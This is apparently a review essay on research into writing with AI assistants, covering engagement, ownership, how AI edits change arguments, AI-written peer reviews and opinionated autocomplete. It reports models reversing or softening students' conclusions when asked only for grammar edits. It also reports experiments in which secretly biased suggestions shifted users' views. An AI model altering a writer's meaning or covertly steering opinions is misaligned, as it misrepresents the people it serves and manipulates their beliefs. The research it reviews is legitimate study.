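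Participants quickly got better at quoting from their own essays. By the second session, nearly everyone in the search and unaided groups could do it, and by the third, only 6 of the 18 ChatGPT users still failed to quote correctly. They probably improved because they now knew the question was coming. In the copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a tool also made up most of the loss in memory when they knew they would be tested.

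The ChatGPT group did not seem to work harder on its essays in the meantime. The preprint's summary describes the group's third session as low effort and "mostly copy-paste", with minimal editing and results close to ChatGPT's default answer. If people were pasting more but quoting better, some of them had probably just picked out a line to remember. The first session is therefore the fairest test of what people take in without trying, because they didn't expect to be asked for a quote.

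The copying is more direct evidence of low engagement than the EEG. It also looks like the same people drifted from supportive to directive use over a few months. But the conditions encouraged copying. No grade depended on the essays, and some participants complained about the time limit, which Stanković and colleagues think may have made people rely on their tools more than they normally would. Participants may also have found their third short essay in the laboratory less interesting to write than their first.

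The researchers also asked participants whose essay it was. After the first session, 16 of the 18 unaided writers claimed full ownership, compared with 9 in the ChatGPT group and 6 in the search group. The abstract reports the lowest ownership in the ChatGPT group, even though fewer searchers claimed the whole essay. Most of the other searchers whose answers the preprint gives claimed 70 to 90 per cent, whereas three ChatGPT users said the essay was not theirs at all. Kosmyna and colleagues link low ownership to a "diminished sense of cognitive agency". Stanković and colleagues reply that the question was about authorship, and that people who said they had written only part of an essay may have been right.

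They also found that the preprint was selective in reporting results that favoured the tools. According to its discussion, unaided writers were more satisfied with their essays. But in the first session they were less satisfied than both other groups, and their satisfaction never reached that of the search group.

### The fourth session and "cognitive debt"

The preprint's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", the suspected lasting harm from relying on AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because it saves time now but takes more time later. Software researchers have since also used "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of the system it is building. This can happen even if each programmer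 thinks as well as before.

To show that AI use creates a cognitive debt, researchers need to take the AI away and find that people do worse than they would have done if they had never used it. Low engagement during the task isn't enough, since people who use a calculator think less about the arithmetic at the time, but most can still add without one. Only the fourth session of the MIT experiment is relevant to whether AI use creates such a debt.

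In that session, the nine former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and had weaker alpha and beta connectivity than the unaided group had reached earlier. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as under-engagement left over from using ChatGPT. But their summary also reports that the former ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than the unaided group had in its first session. This is arguably the more natural comparison, because both groups were writing their first unaided essay of the experiment, and it shows no debt. The unaided group's connectivity had risen with practice over the following sessions. The former ChatGPT users had not had that practice, which may explain their weaker connectivity without any loss of ability.

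The comparison is also harder because people in the fourth session chose from questions they had already answered. Returning to a familiar question takes less planning, which might lower connectivity whatever tool they used the first time. Stanković and colleagues say that the study needed a comparison group that wrote on a familiar question with the same tool as before. The former ChatGPT users also repeated phrases from their earlier sessions. The preprint treats this as a bias towards ChatGPT's vocabulary, but they may just have remembered their last essay on the subject.

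The preprint contradicts itself about how well people could quote their essays in the fourth session. According to Stanković and colleagues, the results section says the former ChatGPT users quoted correctly more often, while the discussion says the people who had just switched to ChatGPT did. The summary table lists "high memory recall" for both groups. Until the preprint is corrected, this session offers no usable evidence about memory.

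The essay marks don't show a debt either. Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". Yet they report in their summary that teachers and an AI judge both gave high scores to the essays the former ChatGPT users wrote unaided. They also mention low accuracy marks among the unaided group's essays in the second session.

The nine people who switched in the other direction, getting ChatGPT after three sessions without it, had higher connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in any session. They also asked ChatGPT for information more often. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that people may stay more engaged if they write by themselves first and bring in AI later. The idea is reasonable to test, but these nine people were also using a new tool on a familiar topic, and either could explain the difference.

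Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, published within weeks of the preprint, also reported that outside scientists urged caution about such a small experiment. With nine people in each group, one or two unusual participants can change an average considerably, and the 18 who returned may not have been typical of the original 54.

Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, extend the idea into a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students delegate work to AI, their skills weaken, and they delegate more because they need the AI more. The researchers surveyed 299 students in science and technology subjects and found that neither seniority nor experience with AI automatically made students more responsible users. This counts against the assumption that students will grow out of careless use. But they say only that their findings "raise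 the possibility" of a cycle. A survey can record students' habits and attitudes, but showing that delegation weakens skills would require repeatedly testing the same students without AI.

### Where the preprint stands

Kosmyna and Hauptmann have been more careful in public than many of their readers. In a list of frequently asked questions (2025), they answered "No!" to a question about whether language models are making people "dumber", and asked journalists to avoid "brain rot", "brain damage" and similar terms. They also said peer review had begun and would probably take months.

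The June 2025 preprint of "Your Brain on ChatGPT" says that the results demonstrate "a likely decrease in learning skills". The abstract on the project's website softens this to a need "to explore further any potential changes in learning skills". The second wording fits the evidence much better, since no part of the experiment tested learning skills before and after. The researchers appear to have updated the preprint itself at the end of December 2025, but the MIT Media Lab still lists the study as a preprint, and they do not seem to have published a reply to Stanković and colleagues.

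### Evidence from logs

Other researchers have looked for signs of engagement in what writers do on screen. The phrase "metacognitive laziness" comes from one such experiment, *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2025). *Metacognition* is thinking about one's own thinking. In writing, it includes working out what the task requires, planning an approach, and checking whether the draft does what it should.

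Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, a human expert they could chat with, a set of writing analytics tools, or no extra support. They recorded what students did on the computer and used the records to infer when each student was, for example, planning, reading or evaluating. The records measure behaviour such as mouse clicks, so linking them to mental processes takes some interpretation.

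The groups differed in how often they went through these processes and in what order. The ChatGPT group's essays improved the most, but its members did not gain significantly more knowledge of the subject than the others, and they were no better at applying it elsewhere. Fan and colleagues warn that students may come to depend on the AI and leave it to do the planning and checking they should do themselves.

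The results don't justify the word "laziness". The four groups reported similar levels of interest and enjoyment after the task, so there is no sign that ChatGPT users cared less. A student who skips a check because the chatbot has already done it may be saving effort sensibly, at least if a better essay is the only goal. The logs can also miss silent checking, such as when a student reads a suggestion from ChatGPT, spots a mistake in it and moves on.

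Still, this experiment has clear advantages over the MIT one as evidence about engagement. It had more than twice as many participants. It also compared ChatGPT with human help, so it could separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of having any help. Its measures relate to recognisable parts of writing, such as planning and evaluating, whereas the MIT experiment measured links between electrodes, which could mean many things.

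### What workers say about their own effort

The largest of these studies, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), relies entirely on self-report. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real examples of using it, including many writing tasks. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took compared with doing the task without AI.

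Workers reported some critical thinking in about 59 per cent of the examples. For each of six kinds of mental activity, most examples involved less effort than usual, from 55 per cent for evaluation to 79 per cent for comprehension. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

The survey can't show that trusting AI makes people stop thinking. Somebody who has AI write a routine meeting reminder may both trust it and think little about the task because the task is easy. The workers also had to compare their effort with how hard they imagined the task would have been without AI, and people are not very good at judging this. Some may have felt that they thought less critically just because the work went smoothly.

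Workers in the survey described putting less of their remaining effort into gathering information and more into verifying what the AI gave them, and less into solving a problem and more into fitting the AI's answer to their needs. This matches the difference between composing a text and revising someone else's draft, and other researchers have observed a similar shift from writing to reading. A worker who checks every figure in an AI-drafted report may be thinking hard, but about different questions from those a writer faces in a first draft.

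Lee and colleagues' respondents often skipped checking the AI's output when the task seemed unimportant or they were short of time. This is sensible for something like a meeting reminder. The researchers worry that people who never exercise their judgement on routine work will be out of practice when a difficult case comes up, but their survey measured how much effort people thought they made, so it can't establish whether this happens.

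## Do writers still feel that the text is theirs?

In the MIT experiment, half of the ChatGPT users did not claim full ownership of their first essay. That finding comes from a single interview question. Other researchers measure psychological ownership with a short questionnaire, which lets them compare different kinds of AI help.

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) measured writers' sense of ownership with four questions, each answered on a seven-point scale. Two were "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?" and "How responsible do you feel for the text you wrote?" The other two were about personal and emotional connection to the content. The ownership score is the average of the four answers.

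People who score high on one of these questions usually score high on the others, but the questions don't all measure the same thing. Someone who wrote every word of a message to their landlord about a leaking tap might answer 7 for ownership, 7 for responsibility, 3 for personal connection and 1 for emotional connection, which gives an overall score of only 4.5.

The score can also differ from what a person contributed. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) traces the feeling of ownership to controlling a thing, putting something of oneself into it and knowing it well. A writer can do all three while typing few of the words, and typing many words doesn't guarantee that the writer cares about them.

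People also forget what they contributed. For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution, working sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95 per cent lower than when the person had done both. If people were right nine times in ten about their unaided work, they would be right only about three times in ten after a fall of that size. Participants also overestimated how accurately they had identified the sources.

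### Disowning a text but signing it

What people feel about a text can also differ from what they claim in public. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people in July 2022 to each post four postcards from New York on a website. Participants wrote one themselves, and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 postcard, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last as it was.

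Participants then marked a point on a line from "me" to "AI" to show who each text should belong to. They placed all three AI postcards closer to "AI" than the one they had written themselves, and being able to edit the text made no significant difference. Yet for each AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI when they filled in the author's name. Most of the others signed with their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the *AI ghostwriter effect*.

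How often people hide the AI's part seems to depend heavily on the form they fill in. In a second experiment, 71 of 96 people credited the AI when they chose the author from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". An empty box marked "author" may simply make people think of their own name. The stakes were also low, since nobody had been to New York and no friend would receive the card.

The second experiment also compared AI with a human ghostwriter. Each participant got one postcard supposedly written by an AI and one supposedly written by a person called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written them all. Slightly more people credited the human (79 of the 96) than the AI. Participants also felt the text was slightly more their own (by 0.21 SD) when they thought an AI had written it. Some explained that an AI is a tool, like Word.

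Wasi and colleagues have since found a similar gap, according to *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). People in their study were willing to claim authorship of AI-generated content they did not feel they owned. They felt less ownership of creative content such as poems than of technical content such as emails. Researchers therefore can't use an ownership score to tell whether people will claim authorship of a text, and have to ask about that separately.

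### What a longer prompt restores

People tend to feel less ownership of a text when they contribute less to it. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) showed this by controlling how much people typed. Each of the 31 participants wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write three more from prompts of different lengths. The stories were 150 to 200 words long and about three given nouns, such as an apple, a doctor and a house.

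| What the participant typed | Average ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

People who had to write longer prompts included more of the plot, and the stories came out closer to what they had typed. But longer prompts increased their sense of ownership only up to a point. In a second experiment with 34 people, stories generated from prompts of 200 to 250 words got an average ownership rating of only 4.54, compared with 6.19 for stories people wrote alone. Writing a prompt longer than the story itself didn't make up for having the AI choose the final wording.

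The effort of prompting may matter more than the length of the prompt. In a newer study, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) made short prompts tedious to send. Participants who typed fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The typical prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership, measured here on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 28 to 41 with the button and 47.5 with the slider.

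People's sense of ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding they found the task than to how many words they typed. One participant said that moving the slider created a slightly deeper connection to the story "since I sort of had to work for it". However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the rise in ownership may have come from getting used to the task.

Joshi and Vogel then had 30 new participants write their prompts while an AI offered questions, such as how the relationship between the characters influences the story. With the slider or the delayed button, prompts were more than 100 words longer than in the first experiment, but ownership was not significantly higher. Each experiment had only about 30 people, so a modest gain could have gone undetected.

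### Emails, proposals and cover letters

Joshi and Vogel's participants had the AI write the whole story. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when people write most of the text themselves. In autumn 2025 they recruited 176 people with university degrees in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each wrote three texts of at least 200 words for imaginary technology companies:

- an email proposing a partnership, with no AI
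- a proposal for a new product feature, with a button marked "Ask AI"
- a cover letter for a job application, with a button marked "Ask Emma"

Either button made GPT-4o continue the text with one short sentence in grey, which the writer could accept or ignore. Zhang and colleagues presented Emma as a style and tone coach, but its hidden instructions were to add exactly one sentence of fewer than 20 words and explain nothing, so it never commented on the writer's own sentences. The experiment can therefore show only whether calling such a tool a coach protects ownership, not what a real coach would do.

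For half of the participants, chosen at random, the tool also imitated their style. They uploaded a writing sample, GPT-4o described its style in five points, and each request for a suggestion included that description. One person, whose sample was a short story about gardening, got a cover letter that compared a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". Without a sample, the suggestions tended towards stock phrases such as "innovative mindset".

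Writers' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The AI had supplied about 30 per cent of the words in each. Workload, averaged across six questions on matters such as effort and frustration, fell by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Raters scored the proposals slightly lower for quality than the emails (by 0.28 points out of 7), but the cover letters did not clearly differ from the emails.

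On average, these writers still rated their ownership of the text above the middle of the scale in both AI-assisted tasks. They were also more satisfied with the texts they had written with AI than with the email.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the task changed along with the type of help. Everyone wrote the email alone and the cover letter with Emma. A letter about one's own strengths may feel more personal than an email on behalf of an invented company, in which case using Emma reduced ownership by more than the measured 0.85 points. The proposal may instead feel less personal than the email, which would make the true loss smaller than measured. Zhang and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, which controls for practice and tiredness but not for differences between the tasks. Joshi and Vogel also found a loss when they compared the same kind of text written with and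 without AI, which makes the direction of the effect credible but not its exact sizes.

The comparison between ordinary and style-matched suggestions is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups and both groups did the same three tasks. Style matching raised writers' sense of ownership by an average of 0.43 points and the AI's share of the text by an average of 5 percentage points. Both averages include the email, which everyone wrote without suggestions, so they understate the effect on the other two tasks. The AI's share of the proposals and cover letters probably rose by about 7 percentage points.

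| Task | Change from the email, ordinary suggestions | Change from the email, style-matched suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | −1.15 | −0.91 |
| Cover letter | −1.23 | −0.47 |

Style matching clearly helped only with the cover letter, where people with style-matched suggestions scored 0.86 points higher on ownership than people with ordinary ones. The difference for the proposal was 0.34 points, which could be due to chance. Without style matching, Emma preserved writers' sense of ownership no better than the plain button did.

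### Feeling more like the author while writing less

Zhang and colleagues see style matching as a way to keep the writer's voice. That may be right, because a sentence in the writer's own style may be closer to what the writer would have said. But people who got style-matched suggestions felt more like authors even though the AI wrote more of the text. A company that tuned a writing assistant for the highest ownership scores could end up with one that writes more and is harder to notice.

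Some of the effect may come from what people believe about the tool. Zhang and colleagues' participants had uploaded samples of their writing and may have expected the suggestions to sound like them. In Draxler and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants got postcards from a model trained on their own writing, and the other half only thought they did. Both groups felt about the same ownership, but with 15 people in each group, this is weak evidence.

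Other kinds of personalisation can lower ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two opposing articles and wrote an argumentative essay. For one group, the AI based its suggestions only on the passages they had highlighted. These people highlighted more and read for longer, but edited less and felt less ownership than people whose AI used the full articles. Qin and colleagues think highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" and no longer helped people make sense of what they read. This AI followed each writer's choice of material, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tool copied how the writer sounded.

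A model trained to imitate someone can sound like them and still misrepresent them. Tobias Weinberg, who has a speech impairment and types to communicate, spent seven months collecting his messages and then used a model trained on them for three months. In *I, Robot?* (2026), Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that he avoided swearing and certain jokes because he knew the app was recording him. He also removed expressions that he did not want the model to produce unprompted. The model therefore imitated a better-behaved version of him, and it sometimes brought up private details at the wrong moment. This is one man's experience, so it can't show how common such problems are.

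Some features that increase writers' sense of ownership make them more aware of what the AI wrote, while others make them less aware. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a paper on creative writing with AI, cites a system that tracked which text came from the AI. Writers who used it felt more ownership, apparently because it made them think about what the AI had contributed. Style matching also increases felt ownership, but it does so by making the AI's sentences blend in. The slider increases it partly through physical work that adds nothing to the story. Felt ownership alone is therefore a poor design target. Designers also need to know how much the writer decided and wrote, and whether the writer can tell which parts are theirs.

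### Is it bad to feel less ownership?

People who feel less ownership of a text that an AI helped to write may be right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the AI supplied nearly a third of the words, and ratings of ownership fell by about a sixth of the scale's range. Nobody knows how far they should have fallen, but it would have been stranger if they had not fallen at all.

People have also long accepted this kind of help. Managers sign letters that secretaries wrote, and editors rework books that carry only the author's name. A participant in Draxler and colleagues' study compared a ghostwriter to a personal assistant, who wouldn't necessarily sign their own work. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people felt less ownership when AI was the main writer but were still willing to give up some of their pay for its help. A strong sense of ownership has drawbacks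 too, since co-authors who feel possessive about a text can become territorial and avoid working together again.

Those who see harm in a weaker sense of ownership worry partly that people who feel less responsible for a text may check it less carefully. A job applicant, for example, is accountable for a false claim in a cover letter even if they don't feel responsible for it. The worry is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They also report only the average of their four ownership questions, so it isn't clear how much the feeling of responsibility fell.

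*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a diary study in which some young professionals felt less accomplishment when they used AI, because the work was not challenging enough and they thought the results were worse. Others were more satisfied and felt more creative.

The best evidence of harm comes from a study by Chi and colleagues, in which 470 people reflected on their past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while an AI wrote goals for the others based on their reflections. The AI's goals were more specific and better formed, but people felt much less ownership of them, by 1.38 standard deviations. Two weeks later, 73 per cent of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47 per cent of those with AI-written goals.

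Ownership statistically accounted for part of this gap, but the experiment varied who wrote the goals, not ownership itself. The AI's goals may also have been harder to act on because they were more specific. A goal is also an unusual text because it is worth little unless its owner acts on it. As Chi and colleagues point out, an email has usually served its purpose once someone sends it. The finding probably applies better to a promise or a personal plan than to a product proposal.

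The comparison with secretaries and ghostwriters is weakest when people don't know what is in a text that carries their name. A manager who dictates the gist of a letter and reads the result knows what it says, but many ChatGPT users in the MIT experiment could not quote a sentence from an essay they had just finished. Zindulka and colleagues add that journals and courts may ask people to declare which parts of a document came from AI, sometimes months after writing it, when they may no longer remember.

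Writers can know a text well without feeling that it is theirs. A manager who checks every line of a secretary's letter can answer for all of it without feeling attached to the prose. For routine writing, careful reading matters more than a feeling of ownership. Losing some of that feeling is more serious when writers have to act on the text, or when they wrote it to make something of their own.

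## Does AI help change what the writer says?

Many writers are happy to let an assistant choose some of the words, as long as the text still makes their point. But new wording can change the point, and a writer who skims the result may not notice. Abdulhai and colleagues, who have studied this most broadly, ran an experiment with essay writers, compared human and AI revisions of the same drafts, and analysed AI-written conference reviews.

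### Essays that took fewer sides

In the experiment mentioned earlier, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They were randomly assigned to either a group of 55 with a chatbot or a control group of 45 who wrote unaided. Of the 55 with a chatbot, 27 used it heavily.

GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. If the reported test compared those two shares, its test statistic implies that roughly 42 per cent of essays were neutral in the control group and 71 per cent among heavy users.

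Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group did, and much less in their own voice. Yet they were just as satisfied with the result and found the writing no easier. Light users gave similar ratings to the control group, and their essays were about as varied.

However, the 68.9 per cent figure compares only the heavy users with the control group, and people chose how heavily to use the AI. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have kept the benefit of random assignment.

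Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays fail to convey what their users think. The experiment does not establish this, because the questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits but not views on money and happiness, so there is no record of what the heavy users would have argued without AI.

The chatbot's answers make it plausible that AI changes what writers say. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the chatbot began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted" and ended by warning that extra money adds less and less happiness. Anyone who pasted in that answer would have a neutral essay, whatever their own view.

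This participant didn't paste in the chatbot's answer, and argued that money can certainly lead to happiness, though it isn't the main factor. But the body of the essay covers basic needs, experiences and freedom, which were headings in the chatbot's answer, in the same order. Another participant asked for comments on a draft and copied the chatbot's new opening verbatim. Abdulhai and colleagues count both as light users because the AI generated little of their text. Even with light use, the AI may supply many of the reasons for a writer's position without changing the position itself.

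### Edits that change the argument

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the assumption that asking an AI to correct a finished draft is safer than asking it to write one. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

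One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's judgement. Claude still concluded that America was not ready, so the argument no longer makes sense.

Other changes are easier to miss. A second student called self-driving cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help" and kept that sentence when revising. In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini wrote that they were "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and added a call for well-regulated testing to continue. It also introduced an error by calling Washington, D.C., a state. When asked for what the researchers call a minimal edit, it removed the student's judgment and wrote that self-driving cars "present serious trade-offs".

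According to Abdulhai and colleagues, the models tended to shift essays towards support for self-driving cars. They based this claim on reading examples, so it does not establish how often a conclusion changed. There are also exceptions, such as the second student's essay, which stayed firmly opposed to the cars after GPT-5 mini made a general revision.

The researchers measured changes across all 86 essays using *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers produced by a program trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions generally moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region where none of the students' essays lay.

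How much the models changed an essay depended heavily on the request. The instruction for a "minimal" edit was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites far more than minimal changes. Measured by distance in one embedding, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved essays by 0.24 to 0.35 under this instruction, but only by about 0.04 and 0.05 when asked to revise for grammar.

Grammar edits also changed essays more when the model was given the expert's comments. Gemini's edits moved essays by 0.012 without the comments and 0.033 with them, and GPT-5 mini's by 0.013 and 0.042. These figures come from another embedding, whose scale is not comparable. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. A plain request for grammar corrections is therefore much less risky than the study's headline suggests,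 although reversing the meaning of one sentence is enough to spoil an essay.

### How much of the wording changes

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). Let P(w) be the share of the first text made up of the word w, Q(w) its share of the second text, and M(w) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

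where Σ means adding up the results for every word. A word that is missing from a text adds nothing to that text's sum. The JSD is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

Suppose a draft contains only the words "car" (75 per cent) and "vehicle" (25 per cent), and an editor reverses the proportions. Each word's average share is 50 per cent. The first sum is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), or 0.439 − 0.25 = 0.189. The second sum is the same, so the JSD is also 0.189.

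The students' own revisions typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions with the expert's comments, Claude averaged 0.476. GPT-5 mini changed the most, with nearly triple the human figure and many essays above 0.7. Under the "minimal" instruction with comments, which asked the models to "rewrite" an essay to a similar length, Claude averaged 0.570, Gemini 0.576 and GPT-5 mini 0.616. Claude therefore replaced more of the vocabulary under this instruction than when asked to "revise" an essay. The researchers' charts label these averages as distances, a name some software uses for the square root of the JSD, so it is safer to compare them with one another than with the car example.

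A high JSD does not prove that the meaning changed. Replacing every "car" with "automobile" would raise it without affecting the argument. Meaning can also change without raising JSD, since swapping "perks" and "cons" in a sentence can reverse a conclusion but leave the word counts the same.

The models consistently changed the wording. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. One student had joked that self-driving cars sounded like something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini replaced the joke with a phrase about "futuristic fiction".

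The essays about money and happiness showed a similar pattern. Heavy users used about half as many pronouns as the control group and relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing unaided drew more on their own experience. The heavy users' essays may look better supported, but a writer's own experience is often the part only they could have supplied.

### What AI-written reviews look for

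As described earlier, a detector classed about a fifth of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues picked about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one as fully AI-generated. Because both reviews concern the same paper, differences in paper quality cannot explain differences between the reviews.

The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 4 means "borderline reject" and 6 means "borderline accept". The gap is 0.3 points, not the "full point" reported in the study's abstract.

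GPT-4o then picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table gives the approximate share of reviews that mentioned each one, calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Point in the review | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: clarity | 17% | 12% |
| Strength: relevance | 10% | 7% |
| Strength: novelty | 17% | 16% |
| Strength: reproducibility | 2% | 4% |
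| Weakness: clarity | 14% | 6% |
| Weakness: generalisation (whether results hold elsewhere) | 11% | 18% |
| Weakness: scalability | 3% | 7% |

Some of these differences sound larger in relative terms. Abdulhai and colleagues report that AI-written reviews were 136 per cent more likely to mention reproducibility, but this is a rise from about 2 to 4 per cent of reviews. The difference in comments on clarity probably matters more to authors, who are less than half as likely to learn from an AI-written review that their paper is hard to follow. One possible reason is that bad writing slows a human reader far more than it slows a model.

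Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may also be more rushed than their colleagues, and might have said less about clarity even without it. The comparison shows that conferences now receive a different mix of criticism, but not what the same reviewers would have written themselves.

### Suggestions that argue for one side

Nobody instructed the models in these studies to favour a point of view, but other researchers have deliberately biased a writing assistant to test whether this affects what people write and what they believe afterwards. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises early experiments of this kind, which found that people wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions were positive.

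Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, extended the idea to a public issue by asking 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without AI help. For the rest, GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and they could accept it word by word. Half of these people, chosen at random, had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and the other half had one told to argue that it is bad.

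Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Some participants accepted suggestions to finish quickly, and those who spent the least time writing were affected the most, but this explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the AI. Even among those who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, the effect on the opinions in their posts was 0.34 SD.

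The effect on what people said they believed was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Both assistants shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Few participants noticed the bias. Thirty per cent said the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant disagreed with them, compared with only 10 per cent when it agreed.

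The experiment shows only what a biased assistant can do, and ordinary assistants may behave differently. At first, when participants argued strongly against the view GPT-3 had been instructed to favor, its suggestions agreed with them. Jakesch and colleagues therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions in favor of the assigned view. Without such instructions, an assistant might more often reinforce what the writer already thinks.

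Jakesch and colleagues also did not measure participants' opinions before the task. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others fixed this in a later study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who got AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions showed a shift.

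Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions as they wrote. Their attitudes changed less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect, and seeing them while writing seems to matter too.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who got biased suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards the position in the suggestions, while the control group did not shift.

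Warning participants that the assistant was biased didn't help. The researchers told some beforehand and others straight after they had finished, and attitudes shifted just as much in both groups. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might need to appear next to each suggestion. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI so that he knows the idea started with him.

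The experiments don't show why attitudes shift. People may change their stated opinion to fit what they have just written, or infer what they believe from it. They may also just find the AI's arguments easiest to remember when they answer the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a related explanation, that people writing with AI suggestions switch from searching their memory for ideas to judging and building on the AI's. A writer may then never think of an argument they would have found by searching, even if they reject the AI's suggestion.

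It is also unknown whether the half-point shift lasts, because the researchers surveyed participants only minutes after they wrote.

### Do different people's texts become more alike?

Suppose a hundred students write about loyalty and an AI assistant suggests Antigone as an example to all of them. If they use it, each essay may improve, but the essays will be more alike. Researchers call this *homogenisation*.

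Several experiments described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that AI help changes what people write, making their work more similar. When Doshi and Hauser gave writers AI-generated story ideas, the stories got better but more like one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a language model to come up with ideas also produced more similar ones. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. According to *When Stereotypes GTG*, the loss of diversity in Padmakumar and He's experiment depended on how varied the model's suggestions were, so writing with AI may not inevitably make texts more similar.

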